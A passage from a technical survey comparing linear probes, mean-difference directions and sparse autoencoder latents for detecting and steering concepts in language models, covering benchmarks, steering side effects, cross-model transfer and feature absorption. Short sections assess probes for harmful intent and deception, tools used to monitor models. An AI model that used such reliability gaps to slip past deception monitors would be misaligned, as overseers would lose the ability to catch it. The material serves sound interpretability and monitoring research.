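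The full linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent fitted even the training set well. An SAE probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on similar test data, but did distinctly worse on the shifted data. Finetuning the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap to the full probe.

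Smith and colleagues trained full linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to test whether the SAE had lost relevant information. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than a probe trained on the original activations.

| Reconstruction from | Training | Similar test data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE finetuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

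For the original SAE, the loss on shifted data was about 27 times the loss on similar data. Testing only on similar data would have suggested that the reconstruction kept almost everything relevant. These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so their losses cannot be due to a small k.

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the sparse probes failed. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have missed some of the right concepts or learned them imprecisely, or its latents may represent misleading cues just as well as relevant ones. They suspect a mixture of these. The first problem would remain even with a perfect dictionary, but better training might fix the second. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of this experiment and other groups' negative results, though they still consider SAEs useful for exploration.

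*Beyond Liars' Bench*, a 2026 study of deception, compared probes on activations with probes on SAE latents from the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. On most datasets, the probes on latents performed equally well or slightly worse. The main exception was a setting that pressured the model to cause harm, where using latents improved some of the probes.

The other study, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), examined a published deception probe for Qwen3-8B. A linear probe's score on an activation is the sum of its scores on the SAE's reconstruction and on the reconstruction error. Only 26% of this probe's margin came from the reconstruction, and the rest came from the error. Removing the latents most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on reconstructions but almost none on the original activations. By measuring this split first, a researcher can check whether the latents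 could explain the probe.

### Whether a better dictionary would win

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that these results do not show that linear probes are the best possible detectors. Interference can keep a linear probe from reading a concept that has its own direction, as in the earlier example of two features stored on one line. This problem may not show up during training. If concept 1 appears only with concept 2 in the training data, a probe for concept 1 can partly rely on concept 2, and will then fail when concept 1 appears with concept 3 instead.

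They tested this on synthetic data, withholding certain combinations of concepts from training. With the true dictionary, the FISTA algorithm described earlier gave an accuracy of about 0.97 on the withheld combinations, however many concepts there were. With a dictionary learned using FISTA, accuracy was 0.92 for up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With many more concepts, the learned dictionary became inaccurate and the linear probe did better. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

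They also ran FISTA with a learned dictionary on eight text-classification tasks from SAEBench, using Gemma-2-2B. Its mean accuracy was 95.79%, compared with 95.62% for a linear probe and 94.63% for a TopK SAE. It beat the SAE on all eight tasks, so some of the usual gap between SAEs and probes comes from how SAEs are trained. Its 0.17-point lead over the linear probe falls just short of significance at the 5% level, with three runs of each and standard errors of 0.06 and 0.04. The tasks don't withhold any combinations of concepts, so nobody has yet shown the advantage that the theory predicts on real text.

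### Letting people choose the latents

In a reply to the DeepMind post, interpretability researcher Samuel Marks argued that sparse probing is a poor test of SAEs. It tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few reasonable concepts, and Marks saw no strong reason to expect that, even with a perfect decomposition into understandable latents. He argued that a fair test of interpretability would use people's ability to understand the latents, by having a person inspect them and either keep only the relevant ones or remove the misleading ones.

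Marks's example is a classifier that has learned gender along with profession, the problem behind the SCR score described earlier. A person can remove the gender latents without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Few other methods can work without such examples. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on this task, so success on it is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

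One of the DeepMind researchers answered that SAEs should still be useful for tasks people care about. The researcher would have accepted a slightly lower score, but thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts, or that harmful intent was not a single concept in the model.

Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something close to a whitelist, using a language model instead of a person. For three of the shifted tasks, they selected eight latents each and had the model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. Using only the top latent instead of all eight raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but pruning failed on the third. The gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift. Removing misleading latents cannot help much when none of the remaining ones responds to the concept in its new form, and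 in the "living room" task the top-ranked latent was the one that did not activate on French text.

Three tasks are too few to settle Marks's point, and descriptions based mostly on English text may mislead human judges too. A better test would have people choose latents without seeing the shifted data, then compare the result with a full probe whose training set had been cleaned with equal care.

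### Finding misleading cues without an SAE

Inspecting latents helped both teams find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their two classes well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main experiment. This also helped the full probe, which might otherwise have learned these cues and transferred less well.

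Simple baselines can also expose spurious cues in a dataset. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent with an AUROC of 0.82 that fired mainly on punctuation. AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and human texts with a space. They then ran a logistic-regression probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. Its highest scores were also on punctuation, so looking at its top examples would have revealed the problem without an SAE.

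A standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences gave a similar result. One latent often fired on clearly ungrammatical sentences labelled as grammatical, such as "He will can go". Logistic regression identified similar labelling errors. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from the dataset's labels in a quarter of cases.

On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels, probably because a single latent isn't flexible enough to fit the labelling errors. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Conveniently, many SAE latents already have public descriptions, and several latents can separate cues that a probe merges into one direction.

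All the tests so far began with a concept the researcher could name. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are weakest on such tests, and that their main strength is suggesting concepts nobody had thought to label. A detection score cannot measure that strength, because someone has to label the concept before the score can be calculated.

### Reversing the probe

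High detection accuracy shows that an activation contains information about a concept, but not how much of the activation's variance the concept accounts for. Suppose an activation is (10s, p), where s and p are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. A probe can detect either variable with perfect accuracy, but s accounts for about 99% of the variance and p for about 1%.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure this with an encoding probe, which predicts the activation from known features instead of predicting a feature from the activation. They fit a regularised linear regression from all the features to the activation, and record the share of variance it leaves unexplained on test data. They then refit it without one feature:

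contribution = unexplained variance without the feature − unexplained variance with all features

In the example, the contribution is 0.99 for s and 0.01 for p. Unlike decoding scores, this measure puts all features on one scale. In the speech model wav2vec2, for instance, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures don't show which feature contributes more to the activations, partly because the two tasks differ in difficulty. When measured with the encoding probe, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity, even though they were harder to decode.

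The difference was clearest in a version of the model finetuned to recognise speakers. In its top layers, ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds well above the baseline, but information about speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. Without speaker identity, the regression explained hardly any of the variance.

The method also helps separate correlated features. Many words are almost always the same part of speech, so a probe that seems to detect grammar might be detecting words instead. Shen and colleagues gave the regression both kinds of information and removed each in turn. Removing grammatical information increased the unexplained variance even when word information remained, both in wav2vec2 and in the text model BERT, so the activations contain grammatical information that the word features don't supply.

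Contributions depend on which features the researcher includes and how detailed each feature's description is. If two features always occur together, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear to contribute zero unless the researcher also removes them together. A feature with a small contribution may still matter to later layers, because the method measures variance rather than how those layers use the feature.

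SAE training also rewards explaining variance, so an easily decoded concept might have no clear latent because it explains little of the variance. In the example above, an SAE that ignored p would lose only 1% of the variance. Running both a decoding probe and an encoding probe would help a researcher recognise such cases.

### An example from physics

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) compares three methods on one set of activations. The model reconstructs the directions of neutrinos from pulses of light in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. It summarises each event in 256 numbers, and the SAE has 1,024 latents. The detector flags some pulses as "auxiliary", meaning more likely to be noise, and an event with few such pulses counts as clean. The table gives the AUROC of the best-suited latent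 and of the tenth principal component, neither of which was trained on labels.

| Events to detect | SAE latent | Tenth principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.911 | 0.846 |
| Mostly auxiliary pulses | 0.840 | 0.847 |
| High total charge (bright) | 0.532 | 0.848 |

PCA and the SAE both found an axis from bright, clean events to dim, noisy ones, so the axis is probably not an artifact of SAE training. The principal component represents both ends with one direction, while the SAE uses two latents, as SAEs often do for concepts that have two opposite ends. The latent for clean events had a counterpart in all four SAEs trained from different random starts, and the counterpart passed every control in three of them. The latent for noisy events passed every control only in the first SAE.

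Supervised probes detected more than individual latents did. One probe predicted which events the model would reconstruct inaccurately, with an AUROC of 0.925, although no single latent passed the tests for that property. For the duration of an event, a probe on all the latents explained 78% of the variance, while the best single latent explained 36%. A probe needed 32 latents to reach 90% of the full probe's score. The SAE's code contained this information, but a researcher who examined latents one at a time would have missed much of it.

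## Comparing how well each basis changes behaviour

How well a direction detects a concept may not predict how much it changes a model's behaviour when added to the activations, so researchers have to intervene on the model to compare bases. They need to make this comparison carefully, because almost any direction changes the output if it is scaled up enough.

### Comparing at an equal side effect

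Every direction should be tested at the same layer and token positions, on the same prompts, and with the same operation. Adding a fixed multiple of a decoder direction moves every activation by the same amount, while fixing the latent at a chosen value moves the activation further if the latent was inactive than if it was already near that value.

Strength is harder to equalise. Two directions of length 1 can disturb a model by very different amounts, since later layers respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore hold the disturbance fixed instead of the strength. They measure it on neutral text:

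K = average over neutral sentences of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is zero if steering leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as they become more different. The researcher tries each direction at several strengths and records its effect at the strength where the KL divergence reaches a preset value.

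Suppose direction A raises the log-odds of a positive word by 0.5 with K = 0.004, and direction B raises them by 0.4 with K = 0.001. For small pushes, the effect grows in proportion to the strength of the push, and K grows with the square of the strength. Halving A's strength therefore reduces K to 0.001 and the effect to 0.25, so B is the better direction when both have the same side effect.

Steering along a random direction at the same K shows how much effect any push would have. In one of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, three models answered factual questions and could reply "I don't know". On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering toward "unknown" raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction.

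K is measured only on the next token after ordinary sentences. A steered model could have a low K and still fail to follow instructions or become incoherent partway through a long answer, so generated text needs a separate check.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) puts probes, SAEs and lenses into a common form so that they can be compared. It treats each method as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the activation into the method's own coordinates, the researcher changes one coordinate, and the decoder converts the result back into an activation for the rest of the model. A probe has no decoder of its own, so the researcher has to choose what to write back, and the probe's weights can be a poor choice. The paper scores every method on how often the edit has the intended effect and how coherent the text remains. Lenses did better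 than SAEs and probes on simple edits, but edits often made the text less coherent, and prompting worked better than editing activations.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same concepts. It drew 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept's training set had 72 texts that contained the concept, written by a language model, and 72 that did not. The detection test added harder negatives that used a related word in another sense.

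For steering, the model answered ten general instructions at 14 strengths. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives a score of 0. Five instructions determined the best strength for each method and concept, and the other five determined the final score. The table shows averages over the four layers.

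| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA finetunes a model with little compute by training small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, trains one direction per concept to both detect the concept and make the model write about it.

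The probe and the mean difference detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference has more than twice the steering score. Choosing latents by AUROC instead of by description raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Detection was fairly easy here, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

The gap between mean differences and SAEs is smaller than the averages suggest. When Wu and colleagues compared each method with SAEs concept by concept, counting ties as half a win, the mean difference won 58.7% of the time and ReFT-r1 won 81.8%. Both methods learned from labelled examples of the concept, whereas the SAE method used only a latent and its description.

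That description may be wrong. If a latent described as "baseball" really responds to sports scores, the benchmark tests it on the wrong concept, while the supervised methods learn baseball from the examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions favour individual tokens over broader ideas, and that this explains part of the SAEs' poor results. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were also trained on the base model, but the test used the instruction-tuned version.

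AxBench compares each method at its own best strength, so the side effects may differ. This suits a user who wants the best result, but it doesn't show which direction has the larger effect for the same amount of damage. Wu and colleagues get closer to that comparison by plotting the concept rating against the instruction rating as the strength changes. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating at every level of instruction-following.

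### Choosing latents with labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) tested how much of the SAEs' poor result came from the automatic descriptions of latents. They replaced these descriptions with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each pair of latent and tag, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs on each forum.

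They steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents at layers 17 and 32, choosing a strength for each latent separately. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline (around 0.6 for this model), though prompting still scored higher. Latents with randomly chosen automatic descriptions did about as badly as in AxBench, so the new way of selecting latents explains most of the improvement. Removing the filter for effect on the output made only a modest difference, so latents that detected a tag well mostly steered toward it too.

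Jørgensen and Hansen started from everything the SAE had learned and kept the pairs that matched best, whereas AxBench starts from a fixed list of concepts. They show that some SAE latents steer well, but a user who needs a particular concept may not find one for it. The LoRA figure also comes from AxBench's concepts and layers, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not test mean differences on the new tags. Their result therefore weakens AxBench's evidence against SAE directions but doesn't show that these directions beat mean differences.

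They also found answers that clearly matched the tag but received a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the language model did, but the model's ratings showed no clear bias towards one method. Harsh ratings can lower every score without changing the ranking, but a concept rating of 0 makes the whole answer score 0, so even a few mistaken zeros matter.

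### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Control can mean making a concept appear in the text, but it can also mean changing one variable in a model's reasoning without changing others. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) test this second kind in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. As in RAVEL, which is part of the benchmark, they replace part of one prompt's activation with the same part of another prompt's.

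For example, the correct answer to one multiple-choice question might be the fourth option, D, and the correct answer to a second question, with options labelled W to Z, might be the second option, X. If the researcher transfers only the answer's position from the second question to the first, the model should choose the first question's second option, B. If they transfer only the answer's label, the model should write X. The score is the share of transfers that produce the predicted answer.

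Mueller and colleagues tested three sets of directions found without labels: the activation's own coordinates, its principal components and SAE latents. For each set, they used labelled examples to learn which elements to transfer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learned the directions themselves by training on the outcomes of transfers. The table gives the average score over layers as a percentage, with the best layer in brackets. The carry column is for Llama-3.1-8B and the others are for Gemma-2-2B.

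| Directions | Answer position, science questions | Answer position, colour questions | Continent of a city | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Coordinates | 63 (80) | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 54 (70) | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 43 (74) | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

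SAE latents generally did no better than plain coordinates, and did clearly worse on answer position. DAS had the best averages in these columns, but it was trained on the same score the benchmark reports. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper reference point for the unsupervised methods. The benchmark has no mean-difference baseline, so it doesn't show whether a simpler supervised direction would have done as well.

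Mueller and colleagues call the coordinates "neurons", but most of these tests use coordinates of the residual stream, so the result is weak evidence about the MLP neurons that Goodfire studies. The score also doesn't account for how many elements a method transfers. A selection of several hundred coordinates could score well without being easy to interpret, while an SAE might need only a few latents and score no higher for it.

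No method did well on the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues give the example of replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero. This should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Llama showed only faint signs of this, and Gemma was at chance. Either the models do not compute a separate carry, or they represent it in a way that no set of linear directions captures.

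*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on this track from later entries to the benchmark that used non-linear functions or small neural networks during training. Interventions can therefore achieve more than linear directions allow, including those from DAS. However, a flexible network might compute the variable itself instead of finding where the model stores it, so these scores need strong controls.

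### Why the best detector can be a poor lever

A two-dimensional example is enough to show why the probe and the mean difference differ in AxBench. Suppose the average activation with a concept minus the average without it is Δμ = (1, 0), so only the first coordinate's average differs between the two groups. Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

The second coordinate still helps detection, because it gives information about the noise in the first. If the second coordinate is 1 above its average, the first will typically be 0.8 above its group's average for reasons unrelated to the concept. A good detector subtracts that amount. For normally distributed groups with the same covariance matrix Σ, the optimal probe is

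w ∝ Σ⁻¹ Δμ = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

or (1, −0.8) after rescaling. Both directions separate the group averages by 1. Along the mean difference, the standard deviation within a group is also 1. Along the probe, the variance is 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8² = 0.36, so the standard deviation is only 0.6. The AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the separation divided by the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.76 for the mean difference and 0.88 for the probe.

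The cosine between the two directions is 1/√1.64 = 0.78. A step of length 1 along the probe direction raises the first coordinate by 0.78 and lowers the second by 0.62. Subtracting the second coordinate cancels noise when a researcher uses the probe to read an activation. When the researcher adds the probe vector to change behaviour, lowering that coordinate only shifts an unrelated variable, with side effects that depend on how later layers use it.

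Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) described this difference for brain recordings in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. They call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal appears in the data a pattern. For a single linear detector, the two are related by

pattern ∝ (covariance of all activations) × filter

With equal group sizes, the covariance of all activations in the example has rows (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying it by the filter (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0), which points along the mean difference. Computing the covariance doesn't require labels, so a researcher who has a published probe but not its training data can estimate the probe's pattern from ordinary activations and steer with that pattern.

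An SAE's encoder direction works as a filter, and its decoder direction is closer to a pattern, so Jørgensen and Hansen take decoder directions to represent what an SAE has learned. A pattern may still include more than the intended concept. If the polite texts in a dataset are also longer, the difference in mean activations between polite and other texts will contain length as well as politeness, and steering along it will change both.

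### Between the probe and the mean difference

Earlier studies compared a probe with a mean difference and nothing in between. Sadeghi and Becker tested a continuous family of directions that runs from one to the other:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

The matrix I is the identity. When λ is small, the direction makes full use of the covariance and resembles the optimal probe. As λ grows, λI swamps the covariance and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, the family looks like this:

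| λ | Direction | Cosine with mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 |

A real model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and the researcher has too few examples to estimate Σ well, so some correction helps even for detection. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per dimension within a group.

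The experiments tested steering on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The effect on truthfulness was the change in how much more likely the model was to give the true answer than the most likely false one. The effect on sentiment was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was". For each model and concept, all directions were compared at the same K, which was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats.

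In all three models, the directions at τ or 3τ detected both concepts best, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98. The directions that steered best were between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at τ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. In Gemma, the mean difference steered both concepts even though its AUROC was only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment.

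The pattern also held when Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten layers in each model. They identified the directions that scored within one standard error of the best, separately for detection and steering. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the steering range lay further toward the mean difference than the detection range did, though the two overlapped in four of these 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. Neighbouring layers of the same model tend to behave alike, so these results amount to far fewer than 60 independent confirmations.

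Most of the result follows from assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour. A direction's effect is then its cosine with the mean difference multiplied by the strength that the limit on K allows. The directions at the probe end steered weakly because they had cosines of 0.25–0.46 and could be applied at only 1.3–1.5 times the mean difference's strength. This calculation correctly predicted where steering would be best in all six combinations of model and concept.

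The exact best direction for steering was much less stable. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half. The resulting direction beat the mean difference by 31% in Llama, 56% in Qwen and 27% in Gemma. But they had estimated the directions from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained 24 words and a closing phrase. When they also estimated the directions from the steering prompts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

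The results also depended on the layer and the steering method. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference at the main layer, but some did at other layers. When Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations toward a direction instead of adding it, intermediate directions beat the mean difference by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. The rotation acted more strongly on the task prompts than on the neutral text used to measure K, which favoured these directions. A researcher can therefore start from the mean difference, and should test any intermediate direction on held-out prompts that match the intended use.

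### Moving directions between models

A direction from one model has no meaning in another without a map between their activations. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map M from model A to model B on 12,800 neutral texts, and a separate map R from B to A. A steering vector δ is a change in A's activation, so it becomes Mδ in B. A probe w scores an activation, so the researcher must first map B's activation h to A. The score is w · (Rh) = (Rᵀw) · h, so the probe in B is Rᵀw. For the same reason, rescaling a coordinate changes probes and mean differences in opposite ways.

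Moving a direction to another model with the wrong rule can remove almost all of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker moved mean differences from Gemma to other models. Those moved with the rule for steering vectors had 62–81% of the effect of the target models' own mean differences, while those moved with the rule for probes had almost none.

Probes transferred between models better than mean differences did when each was transferred with the right rule. In all 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models, with two concepts for each), the transferred probe's AUROC exceeded 0.5 by 81–91% as much as the target model's own probe's did. A transferred mean difference had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own. In 11 of the 12 cases, this percentage was lower than the probe's.

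The comparison favours the probes because AUROC changes little near its maximum of 1. The probes kept 65–79% of their separation d, and did better than the steering vectors on this measure in 9 of 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect may come from the maps rather than from a difference between the models.

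Vectors that pointed in different directions could still have similar effects. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had 72% and 70% of its steering effect.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this problem is general: behaviour alone cannot show which steering vector is the right one. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

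change in output = α J v

The matrix J contains the sensitivity of each output score to each activation coordinate, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. If a vector u has no effect on the output, so that Ju = 0, then adding any multiple of u to v gives a steering vector with the same effect as v.

For example, suppose the output depends only on the sum of two coordinates. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all have the same effect, although the first two are perpendicular. Three methods could each return a different one of these vectors, and we could not distinguish them by measuring the output.

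The proof assumes that the push is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, that J has a rank below the number of dimensions (otherwise no u exists), and that the same u has no effect on any prompt. The last assumption can fail because J changes from prompt to prompt. If the output depends on the sum of the two coordinates for one prompt but on their difference for another, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect on the first prompt and opposite effects on the second. Only one vector has any given pair of effects on the two prompts.

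Venkatesh and Kurapath have only indirect evidence that J has a low rank in real models. They found that activations in Llama-3.1-8B vary in about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show which directions affect the output. They also used only 200 prompts with one activation each, so the activations could not span more than 200 dimensions.

Their experiments test a looser kind of equivalence. They steered two models toward five traits, such as formality and politeness, and added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. Classifiers' ratings of the generated text differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which is negligible by the usual convention. In a separate test, however, adding a perpendicular vector changed the next-token scores by 54–105% as much as the original steering had.

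Two further results are hard to interpret. For sentiment in Llama, a mean difference and a principal component had a cosine of −0.54 but gave similar ratings. The similarity is informative only if each vector changed the ratings substantially, because two ineffective vectors would also give similar ratings. On some prompts, adding a perpendicular vector changed truthfulness and agreeableness ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers, but the measure divides by the spread of the ratings, so extra noise should normally make the measured change smaller.

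The argument still limits what steering can show about two bases. If an SAE latent and a mean difference have a cosine similarity of 0.2 and steer equally well, we cannot tell from steering which one the model uses, or whether it uses either.

Extra requirements can narrow the choice of vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest sparsity, independence between concepts and consistency across settings, but tested none of them. Sparsity would allow only vectors built from a few elements of a dictionary, so the answer would depend on the dictionary. Consistency would require the same effect on many kinds of prompt, which would rule out vectors that match only by accident on a few. Choosing the shortest vector with a given effect gives a unique answer under the linear approximation, (½, ½) in the example, but rescaling a coordinate changes that answer. Measuring K would rule out perpendicular additions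 that leave the rated trait unchanged but disturb the rest of the model's predictions.

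## When a probe direction has no matching latent

Researchers often find that a probe detects a concept almost perfectly while no SAE latent points in a similar direction. Either sampling noise or mismatched activations can cause this, so researchers should rule them out first, as described earlier. Six other explanations are possible, and more than one can apply to the same concept.

| Explanation | What the researcher sees | Separating test |
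|---|---|---|
| Absorption | A latent for the concept fails to fire on certain inputs, where narrower latents fire | Ablate the narrower latent with and without its component along the probe |
| Splitting | No single latent finds most examples, but a few together do | Increase k in a k-sparse probe |
| Two-sided concept | Two latents with opposite directions | Search by absolute cosine, including latents that fire often |
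| Rare concept | No latent responds selectively to the concept | Train an SAE on text rich in the concept, or a larger SAE |
| Reconstruction error | The probe's score comes mostly from the error | Train new probes on the reconstruction and on the error |
| Composite | Different latents fire on different kinds of positive example | Steer with each part separately |

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept perfectly from everything else exactly when a linear probe can. The form of the encoder therefore does not prevent an SAE from having a matching latent.

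### Absorption and the first-letter task

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how a model represents a word's first letter, a concept whose correct value is known for every word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word and found the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. They searched Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

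The geometric search found one or a few latents that clearly stood out for each letter, but no SAE's letter latents matched the probes' F1. The letter latents had high precision but low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and low precision but high recall in SAEs with many.

The probe shows which words a latent misses. In one layer-3 SAE, latent 6510 appeared to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its cosine with the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

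Ablating latent 1085 made the model much less confident that "short" begins with S. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the latent's component along the probe direction and ablated only the remainder. The latent therefore conveyed the first letter through its small component along the probe. A geometric search would probably overlook this latent, since its cosine with the probe is barely above the best match expected by chance, about 0.09.

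To measure how common this is, they first identified the main latents for each letter. They then took the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents fired. A word counted as absorbed if one latent had by far the largest ablation effect and a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe:

absorption rate = absorbed words / words with that letter that the probe detects

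For example, if the probe detects 500 words beginning with S, the main latents miss 60 of them, and 40 of those 60 pass the ablation test, the rate is 40 out of 500, or 8%. Most of the evidence comes from the ablation test, because about one random direction in eight would meet the cosine requirement.

Absorption appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including TopK SAEs and SAEs trained on small Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs and varied widely between letters, with no obvious pattern across layers. This fits the earlier derivation, in which merging a general feature with a specific one reduces the number of active latents by one.

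These rates are probably underestimates, because the test only counts cases where a single absorbing latent dominates and the main latents do not fire at all. In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues let the strength of a parent feature vary slightly. Its latent had an activation of 1.00 when the parent appeared alone, but only 0.22 when the child was also present and 0 when the parent was somewhat weaker. They call this partial absorption. A weaker version appeared even when the child sometimes occurred without its parent.

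The ablation test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the end of the prompt. *SAEBench* therefore uses a version by Karvonen and colleagues that replaces ablation with projections onto the probe direction p. The share of the letter information that latent i supplies is

share = fᵢ(h) (dᵢ · p) / (h · p)

This works at any layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the information. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar projection to give partial credit for partial absorption and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

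Absorption also occurs outside spelling. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Their Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption on Gemma-2-2B.

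Zhang and colleagues point out that a TopK latent can also fail to fire simply because its score is positive but too low to rank among the k largest. The researcher can check for this by looking at the score before the TopK step. If it is clearly positive on the missed inputs, the latent detected the concept but other latents scored higher. In the toy example of full absorption, the score falls to zero.

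### A concept split over several latents

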